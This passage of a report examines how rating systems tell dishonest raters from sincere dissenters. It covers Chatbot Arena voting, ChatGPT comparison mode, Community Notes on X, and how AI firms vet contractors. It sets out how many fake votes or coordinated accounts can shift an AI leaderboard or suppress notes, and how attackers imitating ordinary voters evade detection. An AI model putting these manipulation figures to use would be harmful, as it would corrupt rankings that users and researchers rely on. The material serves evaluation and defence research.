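Neither method does much to protect an honest rater whose view nobody else shares. If NUTMEG compares this rater with a demographic group that disagrees, it will treat the rater's sincere answers as spam, as MACE does. Putting the rater in a group of one doesn't help, because the rater's own answers would then count as the group's true answers, and a malicious rater would look just as perfectly competent as an honest one.

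The truth serum doesn't require groups, but it rewards a view only if the view is more common than people predict. Suppose one person in 100 gives an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions is 3%. That person scores ln(0.01/0.03) = −1.1. Prelec showed only that people can expect to score better by telling the truth than by lying, given what they believe about others, so an honest person with a very rare view can still score badly.

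*Are we chasing ghosts?* proposes a way to measure polarisation that known groups of raters don't explain. In four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, raters' gender and race made a significant difference, but the researchers suggest that current datasets may not contain enough information to analyse rater behaviour thoroughly. A company could use a measure like this to find out whether its rater groups leave a lot of disagreement unexplained, but not to judge whether one unusual rater is sincere. Clear gold questions and repeated items, which Bazaid and Zubiaga used, are more useful for judging an individual rater.

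## Anonymous users as raters: Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's comparison mode

A company can use gold questions and repeated items only if it decides what its raters judge. When anonymous users compare answers to their own prompts, the company has only their votes, often just two or three per person.

### From visitors' votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks the two models, the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the names appear only after the vote. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, estimating one score for each AI model instead of one reward for each response.

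Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 each. They had graduate students fact-check and judge a sample of the comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students agreed with the users 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Users therefore seem to vote fairly carefully, although these comparisons were easy because each paired GPT-4-Turbo with a clearly weaker model.

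### How many votes shift the ranking

Careless votes, like dishonest ones, can distort the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes came from apathetic or malicious visitors, models could move by up to five places.

Two 2025 studies estimated how few votes an attacker would need to change a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr et al., 2025) puts the number at roughly a thousand, based on simulations with an offline copy of the site and about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the lowest-ranked model by four places took only 381. *Improving Your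 Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) reports that hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank on a dataset of similar size.

Neither study changed the live ranking. Several of the site's developers worked on the first study and said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the results.

It's harder to say how many votes an attacker would need today. In experiments on about 100,000 votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*) found that fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise a model two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has over five million votes, so an attacker who needed 2% would have to cast about 100,000. But the 2025 studies found that a far smaller share was enough, probably because the share needed depends heavily on how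 close the neighbouring models' scores are and how many votes each model already has.

### Comparing a voter with an ordinary voter

Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for malicious voters. The site uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary visitor is to vote each way on a given pair of models. It then multiplies the probabilities for all the votes a voter has cast to get the likelihood of the whole record. The products are tiny, so adding logarithms is easier.

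Suppose a visitor judges 20 pairs, and on each one 70% of people prefer the more popular model. A vote with the majority adds ln(0.7) = −0.36 to the log-likelihood, and a vote against it adds ln(0.3) = −1.20. An ordinary voter's total should be around

20 × (0.7 × −0.36 + 0.3 × −1.20) = −12.2

with a standard deviation of about 1.7. A visitor who votes against the majority all 20 times scores 20 × −1.20 = −24.1, almost seven standard deviations lower.

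| Votes against the majority, out of 20 | Log-likelihood | Chance that an ordinary voter has at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −12.2 | 58% |
| 10 | −15.6 | 5% |
| 12 | −17.3 | 0.5% |
| 20 | −24.1 | 1 in 29 billion |

Real pairs aren't all split 70–30, so the site needs a separate calculation for each visitor. It simulates many ordinary voters judging the same pairs and finds the share whose records are at least as unlikely as the visitor's. Huang and colleagues flag the visitor if that share is below 1%. In the example, this flags anyone who votes against the majority 12 or more times.

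The test assumes that the site knows how ordinary people vote on each pair and that a person's votes are independent. Huang and colleagues measured how many malicious votes an account could cast before the test flagged it, and they report the results as curves instead of a single detection rate. The test identified attackers who voted at random when they had no stake in the outcome, but those who imitated ordinary voters in these cases easily avoided detection.

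The proposed defense against imitators is to publish slightly wrong scores. An attacker who copies the published scores will vote a little differently from real people, and the site can check whether a voter's record fits the true scores or the false ones better. If real voters split 70–30 on every pair of models and the published scores imply 60–40, the site would need about 220 votes from one account to catch 80% of imitators while flagging 1% of ordinary voters. Publishing scores that imply 50–50 would cut that to about 55 votes. But larger errors also put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site meant to rank them.

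### The site's earlier test

Chatbot Arena already had a test of this kind in 2024. For each vote, Chiang and colleagues calculated a p-value from earlier votes on the same two models, which was low if few people had made the same choice. They combined each user's p-values into one score and checked it at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users couldn't plan around the checks.

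The Chatbot Arena paper tests its detection method on 25 odd users, who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. The version with the fewest false flags flagged 13 of the odd users and one of the normal ones. The paper reports a 90% true positive rate, but 13 out of 25 is 52%. The 90% appears to be the share of flagged users who were odd, 13 out of 14. That share would be much lower on the live site if odd users were rare there.

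The users it missed had behaved normally some of the time. The test is also rather insensitive. Under the published formula, a user who voted against 70–30 majorities 20 times would score at most 48, but a flag requires about 60. The likelihood test would easily flag the same record.

### Honest voters with the same record

An honest fan of an unpopular model can also score −24.1. Suppose a visitor likes terse answers, and one terse model loses 70% of its comparisons. If the visitor votes for it all 20 times it appears, the record is identical to that of someone paid to promote it. Because the site hides the models' names, an honest fan would probably vote for a rival now and then, so a perfect record is a little more suspicious than a strong tendency, but the likelihood test flags strong tendencies too.

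| Voter | Share of votes against 70–30 majorities | Chance of a flag after 20 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voter | 30% | 0.5% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 25% |
| Honest voter who asks only about a topic on which the less popular model wins 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Honest fan of the less popular models | 70% | 89% |

Both honest voters with unusual records are more likely to be flagged than the person who clicks at random. A simple count of how often each voter agrees with the majority would give the same result.

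The third voter in the table may be quite common. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. A visitor's votes therefore depend on what they ask, and someone who asks about one topic all day will cast a run of votes that lean the same way. This also breaks the assumption that votes are independent. The site could reduce the problem by comparing voters with others who asked similar things, but that would not help with the voter who prefers terse answers.

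*Leaderboard Hacking* suggests looking for users whose votes always improve one model's position, since an ordinary user's votes should help some models and hurt others. This pattern is a more specific sign of promotion than voting against the majority. Checking for it would avoid flagging a user who disagrees with the majority about many models, but it would still flag a sincere user who always prefers the same one.

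### One attacker with many accounts

The likelihood test only works on accounts with enough votes. An ordinary voter has a 2.7% chance of voting against a 70–30 majority three times out of three, which isn't rare enough for a flag at the 1% level. If someone spreads 1,000 votes over 334 accounts, with at most three on each, the test can't flag any of them on pairs like these, even though the combined record would be extremely unlikely. The accounts wouldn't stand out by their size either, since the average visitor had cast only 2.7 votes. Ignoring every account with a short record would exclude many honest voters.

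Huang and colleagues therefore treat defence as a matter of price. In their formula, an attack costs

accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + one-off preparation

where an action is a prompt or a vote. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attacker pays only for the preparation, which they estimate at $440.

Arena chooses which models appear, so an attacker targeting a particular model has to send many more prompts than votes. In the simulation, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 prompts, which would require 2,060 accounts if the site allowed 100 prompts per account. At a hypothetical price of $1 per account, the cost would rise from $440 to $2,500, which is still cheap for a company that wants good publicity. Huang and colleagues estimate that rejecting prompts people have used before, or counting them for less,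 would add about $2.20 per prompt, or about $453,000 for 206,000 prompts. They warn that this defence may not work for every model.

These defences also burden honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest that the site could limit each user to the median number of actions, but about half of ordinary users exceed that. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive for attackers, and most people already have an email address or phone number to log in with. However, some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

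### How the site protects its votes

When Huang and colleagues began their work, Chatbot Arena already used Cloudflare to block bots, limited how fast people could vote, and looked for malicious users. The developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

The operators have also been unusually open. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published its method for identifying anomalous users. LMArena (2025), as the site was later renamed, states in its policy that its ranking code is open, that it releases part of its data, and that it logs changes to its method. This openness lets outsiders check that the operators aren't quietly discarding votes they dislike, but it also shows attackers what to avoid.

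*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) says that such sites use bot detection, but it still recommends logins and identity checks, which suggests that not every voter has to pass them. It also recommends that sites stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Even with these measures, it says, manipulation remains hard to detect if a group shares the work or if each person lies on only some votes. Logins and limits on use seem more promising than any test of voting patterns, because they don't depend on which model a person prefers.

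### Two models of different quality

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. OpenAI could learn a lot from these choices, since users know what they were asking for. But nobody pays them to read both answers, and many may click on either one just to get on with the conversation.

Cai and Li propose a way to measure how attentive each user is without gold questions or repeats. Normally both answers come from the same model. They suggest taking one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, without telling the user. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one will choose each about half the time. In their formula, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

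1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone always paying attention. If μ is 0.8, users with an η of 1, 0.5 and 0 pick the stronger model 80%, 65% and 50% of the time. If the two models are equally good, everyone picks each one half the time, so the choices can't be used to measure attentiveness.

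The simplest version has two types of user, casual and attentive. The company estimates how many users are of each type and how attentive each type is, using the same kind of iteration as in the one-coin model.

1. Start with a guess at the size and attentiveness of each group.
2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given how often they chose the stronger model.
3. Set each group's size to the average of those probabilities. Set its attentiveness to (2s − 1)/(2μ − 1), where s is how often its members chose the stronger model. Each user counts in proportion to their probability of belonging to the group.
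4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If μ is 0.8 and a group chose the stronger model 74% of the time, for example, its attentiveness is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

In one of Cai and Li's simulations, 60% of users are casual, with an attentiveness of 0.4, and 40% are attentive, with an attentiveness of 0.98, while μ is 0.8. With these values, 50 choices separate the two groups fairly well.

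| Choices for the stronger model, out of 50 | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 40 | 97% |
| 35 | 28% |
| 30 | 0.5% |

Cai and Li suggest keeping users who are at least 95% likely to be attentive. Here, a user would have to choose the stronger model at least 40 times, and about 46% of attentive users would miss that threshold by chance. In their training experiments, they used a less strict rule and kept the 80% of users with the highest scores.

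Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and choices grow, provided that μ is known and is the same for everyone. The second condition matters more, because two users with different values of μ can be impossible to tell apart however many votes they cast. A fully attentive user whose questions give the stronger model only a slight edge (μ = 0.6) will choose that model 60% of the time. So will a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose questions the stronger model always answers better (μ = 1). Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the subjects they ask about, or using an existing reward model to estimate μ for each user.

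### What filtering achieved in simulation

Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users who made up to 50 choices each. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. The last column uses the simulated users' true attentiveness, which a real company wouldn't know.

| Models that wrote the two answers | Preference for the stronger model (μ) | Trained on all users | Trained on the top 80% | Filtered by true attentiveness |
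|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula predicts, filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model. In a wider set of eight tests, with two models to train, two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users, filtering raised the win rate every time, by one to eight points.

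These results are encouraging but somewhat circular. The simulated users chose whichever answer a reward model scored higher, except when they clicked at random, and the same reward model's scores then determined which trained model won. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove random clicks, but not that real people would like the resulting model better. On two separate tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, filtering changed the scores by three points at most, usually upwards.

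A real company would also need many choices from each user. With μ = 0.74, it takes about 23 choices to catch 80% of random clickers while wrongly flagging 5% of fully attentive users. With μ = 0.6, it takes about 150. ChatGPT shows these comparisons only occasionally, so many users might never reach either number. Widening the gap between the models would speed up detection, but it would give people worse answers, and Cai and Li point out that very lopsided pairs can make poor training data.

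### A user who prefers the weaker model

Suppose the weaker model writes shorter answers, and a careful user who likes short answers picks it 40 times out of 50. With μ = 0.8, the formula in step 3 would give this user an attentiveness of −1. But Cai and Li's model doesn't allow values below 0, so the user scores the same as someone who clicks at random, and the filter drops all of their choices. Dropping the votes is milder than reversing them, as BoRaEM would, but it still wrongly flags a careful user. The simulations couldn't reveal this error because none of the simulated users had unusual tastes.

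Someone who always clicks on the longer answer without reading it can pass a self-consistency check, and can also pass this filter if the stronger model usually writes more. The filter would remove a malicious user who always picks the worse answer, but probably not one who lies on only one comparison in ten.

The company could at least avoid mistaking the user who prefers short answers for a careless one. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 84,000 chance of choosing the weaker model 40 or more times out of 50, so this user is clearly following some preference. Allowing η to be negative would reveal that, and the company could then review such users separately instead of dropping them with the random clickers.

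## Rater scores in Community Notes

X (formerly Twitter) also lets volunteers choose what they rate, but it keeps a score for each rater and publishes the ratings and the scoring code. In its Community Notes program, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, users write short corrections to posts that may be misleading. Other users rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X displays the note under the post if its overall score is high enough. By December 2025 the program had about 2.2 million notes and 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026).

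X has to distinguish dishonest Community Notes raters from sincere ones who disagree, and a company that collects preference labels to train a model has the same problem. Community Notes raters judge one note at a time instead of choosing between two responses, and their ratings are for ranking notes, not training a model.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Under a simple majority vote, the larger political side would decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, who helped build the program, says in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team wanted notes that people would find helpful even if they normally disagree. The algorithm that tries to find them comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It counts Helpful as 1 and Not Helpful as 0, and predicts each rating as

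predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a global average, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, which X uses to decide whether to display it.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of viewpoint. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

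The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the axis. It receives no information about anyone's politics, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says that the axis typically corresponds to political orientation.

The algorithm also penalises large values, with a penalty five times as large for leniency and helpfulness (0.15) as for viewpoint (0.03). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that this leads the algorithm to explain as much as it can by viewpoint. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if viewpoint can't account for its support.

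Suppose five raters are at +0.4 on the axis (call this the right) and five are at −0.4 (the left). The raters on the right all rate a note Helpful and those on the left all rate it Not Helpful. If the global average and everyone's leniency are both 0.17 and the raters' positions stay fixed, the best fit gives the note a helpfulness of 0.14 and a viewpoint of 1.05. The predicted ratings are then

right: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.14 + 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.90

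left: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.14 − 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.06

These predictions are close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0. If another rater on the right now votes Helpful, the note's helpfulness rises only from 0.139 to 0.145, because the formula roughly predicted that vote. A Helpful vote from a rater on the left would be further from the formula's prediction, and would raise the note's helpfulness to 0.206.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset whose creators rebuilt the ranking process, reports that a note needs at least five ratings and a helpfulness score above 0.40 to be displayed. The table applies that threshold to the same imaginary raters.

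| Ratings | Share Helpful | Note's helpfulness | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five left and five right, all Helpful | 100% | 0.57 | Yes |
| Ten right, all Helpful | 100% | 0.34 | No |
| Five right Helpful, five left Not Helpful | 50% | 0.14 | No |
| 105 right Helpful, five left Not Helpful | 95% | 0.27 | No |

An early version of Birdwatch recommended notes if at least 84% of their ratings were helpful, so it would have accepted the note in the last row. Wojcik and colleagues compared the two approaches in a survey of Twitter users. People with different political affiliations were more likely to find notes helpful if the new algorithm had chosen them.

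The rule makes it hard for one side alone to get a note displayed, but easy for it to block one. If three of the ten raters in the first row switch to Not Helpful, the note's helpfulness falls to 0.31 and X doesn't display it.

This formula penalizes a rater with a steady minority view much less than a single reliability parameter would. A person on the left who rejects notes that appeal to the right gets a position on the axis instead of a low or negative reliability. X also doesn't need to ask for raters' demographic groups, which subgroup models of disagreement require. But one axis can represent only one kind of disagreement, so the algorithm treats a rater who dislikes long notes, whatever their politics, as inconsistent.

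Adding more axes might help that rater, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then start to score notes by agreement between people who differ over writing style, tone or humour. That would be a distraction in political fact-checking, but raters of chatbot answers often disagree about style, so a company that borrowed the method would have to decide which disagreements to adjust for. It would also need several ratings per item.

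### The rater helpfulness score

X also checks each rater's record against the outcomes. The rules are in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of X's documentation, which in its September 2024 version defines a rater's score as

score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings the rater has made, and s is how many of them matched the note's final status of Helpful or Not Helpful. The penalty h is the number of notes the rater rated helpful that a strong consensus of other raters tagged as harassment or abuse.

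For current notes, a rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first got a status. X publishes ratings after 48 hours, so these limits prevent raters from improving their score by copying a known result. Notes that never get a status don't count. If a note's status later flips between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings count if raters made them before the latest flip and within the same 48-hour limit.

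A rater with 15 matches out of 20 valid ratings scores 0.75. If the same rater had also called one abusive note helpful, the score would be (15 − 10)/20 = 0.25.

The Community Notes algorithm scores notes in two rounds. After the first, it calculates each rater's score, drops the ratings of anyone below 0.66, and scores the notes again. To count in the second round, a rater also needs at least one valid rating and at least ten ratings on notes that have five or more ratings. The documentation doesn't describe this exclusion as a ban, and because it depends on the rater's current score, a rater whose score recovers would presumably count again.

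Raters who also write notes must meet two more conditions. They need at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and their notes' average helpfulness must be at least 0.05. Someone who rates well can therefore have their ratings excluded for writing notes that others rate poorly.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* found the ten-rating minimum and the removal of low-scoring raters still in place in 2025. The documentation says the filter improves quality and makes manipulation harder, but calls the rater scores "a simple first approach".

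### Agreement with the outcome

The note formula adjusts for strict raters and for raters with partisan views, but the rater helpfulness score does not. It counts a rating as right if it matches the note's final status and wrong if it doesn't, so a rater's score again depends on agreement with other people.

This is a milder test than agreement with a plain majority. By Selvam and colleagues' count, about 145,000 notes were rated Helpful and 73,000 Not Helpful in January 2025. The other 88% had no final verdict, so votes on most politically divisive notes never affect anyone's score. But the test can exclude an honest rater and keep a careless one, as the following table shows. The calculations are based on the assumptions that each person's valid ratings cover Helpful and Not Helpful notes in the same proportion as the whole site, and that half of the Helpful notes favour each side.

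| Rater | Score | Ratings count in the second round? |
|---|---|---|
| Always clicks Helpful | 0.66 | Just |
| Rejects every Helpful note that favours the other side, but otherwise matches the outcome | 0.67 | Just |
| Has high standards and rejects 60% of notes that become Helpful, but otherwise matches the outcome | 0.60 | No |
| Clicks Helpful or Not Helpful at random | 0.50 | No |

A rater with high standards may read every note carefully. The formula would give this person a low leniency, and their votes would still be informative, especially the rare Helpful ones. The filter drops this rater's votes, yet may keep those of someone who clicks Helpful every time. It could also drop the votes of a specialist who keeps spotting errors in popular notes.

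The second rater in the table could be a sincere partisan or someone trying to suppress the other side's notes. Both would get the same scores, as do the honest dissenter and the malicious rater who cast the same eight votes.

The score is also unreliable for new raters because it requires only a few valid ratings. Suppose an honest rater matches the outcome 75% of the time.

| Valid ratings | Chance that the honest rater falls below 0.66 | Chance that a random clicker passes |
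|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.1% |

Requiring more valid ratings would reduce both kinds of error, but new volunteers would wait longer before their ratings count. X also wants notes to appear quickly, before most people have seen the post.

The score gives raters a reason to predict the outcome instead of saying what they think. Someone who finds a note misleading but expects it to become Helpful scores better by voting Helpful or not voting. X can't tell from the score how many raters do this.

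### How many bad raters it takes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm in simulations, where they knew which notes were truly helpful and which raters were dishonest. Each main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's real data, then ran X's open-source code on the simulated ratings.

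Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm typically withheld around 40% of good notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%. This suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the problem, although the two tests differed in other ways too.

The researchers then added two types of bad rater. One type, indiscriminate raters, rated down every note they considered helpful enough to display. When about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm displayed only unhelpful notes. The bad raters didn't have to coordinate to cause this.

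Coordinated raters rated down helpful notes that leaned to one side and rated all other notes honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all the helpful notes on the targeted side and had almost no effect on the other side's notes. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%.

Suppressing notes probably took more coordinated raters because the formula can attribute some of their one-sided votes to viewpoint. It took fewer when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on the combination of these conditions, between 5% and 19% of raters had to be bad to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

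The system failed so suddenly because the helpfulness filter judges raters by whether they agree with the outcome. While indiscriminate bad raters were below about 10% of the pool, the filter removed most of those who misbehaved regularly. Past about 12%, their votes changed enough outcomes that they no longer seemed to disagree with the result, and the filter stopped working.

Twenty percent of X's 1.3 million raters would be 260,000 people, far more than most attackers could recruit. But the simulated attackers were spread over all the notes, whereas real raters choose what to rate. A much smaller group could cast a fifth of the votes on one note, although the filter might still remove its members if they kept voting against the outcome on other notes.

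The simulations also leave out much of the deployed system. Truong and colleagues describe the scoring formula and the helpfulness filter, but not X's separate checks for raters who act together. Their simulated raters didn't add tags such as "harassment", and their biases all lay on a single axis. The percentages therefore show how much the filter can withstand on its own, and the full system may withstand more.

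### Votes on real notes

X's public data show that notes lose their status, but not why their ratings change. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared because new ratings lowered their score.

Displaying a note brought a surge of votes. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. In their counterfactual analysis, Chuai and colleagues found that the negative votes contributed substantially to the disappearance of displayed notes, but they didn't separate organised campaigns from ordinary partisan reactions.

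Some campaigns to influence ratings are public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note Not Helpful. The note had become Helpful about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status roughly a day later. Reporters found at least 20 other appeals from this channel and a second one. The timing is suspicious, but this case doesn't prove that the appeal was responsible, because almost a third of displayed notes disappear anyway.

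A few very active raters also have a lot of influence, even without an organised campaign. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. Active raters also kept returning to notes on the same people's posts. When the researchers reran X's open-source algorithm without some of these raters, the set of displayed notes changed markedly. They conclude that the outcome often depends on a few dozen people.

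That doesn't make those people malicious. A volunteer who rates thousands of notes may just care about the subject, and removing a prolific rater would change some close decisions under almost any system. The political comparisons cover only about 10% of ratings, because Nudo and colleagues needed to know the party of the person who wrote each post. Their simulations change who takes part but don't model how everyone else would react, so they can't show how many of the missing votes other volunteers would have replaced.

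### X's countermeasures

Selvam and colleagues, including four Community Notes employees, ran simulations on real data and found that coordinated accounts can fake agreement between opposing viewpoints well enough to lift some low-quality notes above the display threshold. They tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards or the extra ratings that honest people add once a note is displayed, so the results don't show how often such an attempt would succeed on the live site.

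X has several safeguards of this kind. The last column gives honest people whom each one might affect.

| Safeguard | What X does | Who else it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated rater detection | Looks for unusual patterns in who rates together, then drops those ratings or checks how much the note's score changes without them | People who follow the same accounts and share a view |
| Rater engagement check | Rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters, and waits for more ratings if the new score is too low | Dedicated volunteers |
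| Minimum support | Requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the axis | Authors of good notes that few people on one side have read |
| Population sampling | Rescores notes using only ratings that X asked for, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the original | Authors of notes on specialist subjects |

The engagement check would exclude about 1,300 of 1.3 million raters, which should reduce the influence of the few dozen people in Nudo and colleagues' results. Like the median, it limits how much certain raters can change a result without anyone having to accuse them of wrongdoing.

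X added population sampling in its work with Selvam and colleagues. It looks like the most promising of the four because it stops attackers from choosing which notes to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need roughly 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. X still accepts ratings from everyone else, so the check need not reduce the number of volunteers.

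X already requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate raters, and that requiring more ratings per note would delay good notes.

These measures mostly keep bad notes from appearing and do less to protect good notes from being suppressed. The engagement check, the minimum support rule and population sampling can all stop X from displaying a note, but none of them restores one that attackers have voted down. Correlated rater detection could help with both problems, since X can remove suspicious Not Helpful votes as well as Helpful ones.

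Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of displayed notes from one side, like the one their coordinated raters caused. This could reveal an attack without identifying anyone, but X would need a reliable way to decide which side a note is on, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack. They also suggest filtering out raters who undervalue displayed notes. This would catch people who deliberately vote good notes down, but it would probably also exclude careful raters with high standards.

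## How AI companies and labelling firms select, score and ban raters

AI companies and the labelling firms that supply their raters publish very little about whom they hire or remove. Most of the public evidence comes from one older research paper, leaked documents and workers who have talked to journalists. X, by contrast, publishes its raters' scores and the code that calculates them.

### How OpenAI chose its raters in 2022

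*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, choosing them with a four-part test.

| Part of the test | What the researchers measured | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic, violent, political or otherwise sensitive text | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
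| Ranking several answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the researchers' own rankings | 75% |
| Writing answers to sensitive prompts | Average mark from the researchers, out of 7 | 6 |
| Naming the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech | Range of groups the team would cover | None |

The researchers treated the cutoffs as guides and used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results. They included the last part because they couldn't legally hire people by demographic group.

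A spammer who clicks at random has practically no chance of reaching 75% agreement over 100 comparisons, but a good rater could easily miss the cutoff too. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A candidate who agreed with the InstructGPT researchers at that rate would score below 75% on such a test about 63% of the time. The real test may have used clearer examples, so we can't tell from this how many good candidates OpenAI turned away.

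People don't always reach 75% agreement even with their own judgments. The student annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged the same pairs of responses twice, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing between the two. The preference implied by their ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a "no preference" answer, but the annotators reversed their preference in about 12% of cases.

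OpenAI's raters, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test therefore doesn't seem to have selected people who agreed more, though the two groups may have judged different material. Its main purpose was to find people who notice harmful content, so the lower agreement doesn't mean it failed.

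Ouyang and colleagues also divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of raters in the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. So a company that wrongly removes a few ordinary raters may notice little difference in its model and have little commercial reason to look for its mistakes. The averages don't show how much less accurate the models were for raters with unusual tastes.

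### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

Companies now also remove raters for using AI. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that colleagues had lost their work for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

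On these projects, some contractors review others' work. They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, too many em dashes or other AI-style punctuation, and very fast work. The internal rules ban AI detection software as unreliable and require reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers also mustn't tell raters why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

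Keeping the clues secret makes sense against cheaters, but an honest rater who writes formulaic prose can't answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it. Speed is also weak evidence, since honest raters get faster with practice.

Most of these clues also come from the rater's writing, so they can help when contractors write critiques of ChatGPT's answers, but not when raters only choose A or B. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that pretrained language models tended to agree with each other more than human annotators did. If many raters paste comparisons into chatbots, they could therefore get higher agreement scores than people who read the responses. Clear gold questions wouldn't help much either, because a chatbot can usually answer them.

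Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a firm that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. In its statement, Mercor didn't explain what counts as confirmation or how often it gets this wrong.

### Scale AI's project for Google

In June 2025, Blum reported in the business magazine Inc., drawing on Scale AI's internal documents, that unqualified contractors had flooded the company's work on Google's Gemini models with shoddy submissions. Scale had meant to staff the programme, called Bulba Experts, with specialists in relevant fields. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* and dates the problem to between March 2023 and April 2024.

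Scale defined spam in its documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Gibberish and pasted AI text are good evidence that someone isn't doing the task, but incorrect information can come from a careful person who doesn't know the subject. A former manager who reviewed contractors' work said clients required certain degrees, but nobody verified that contractors had them. Some "spammers" may therefore have been sincere people whom Scale assigned to work they couldn't do.

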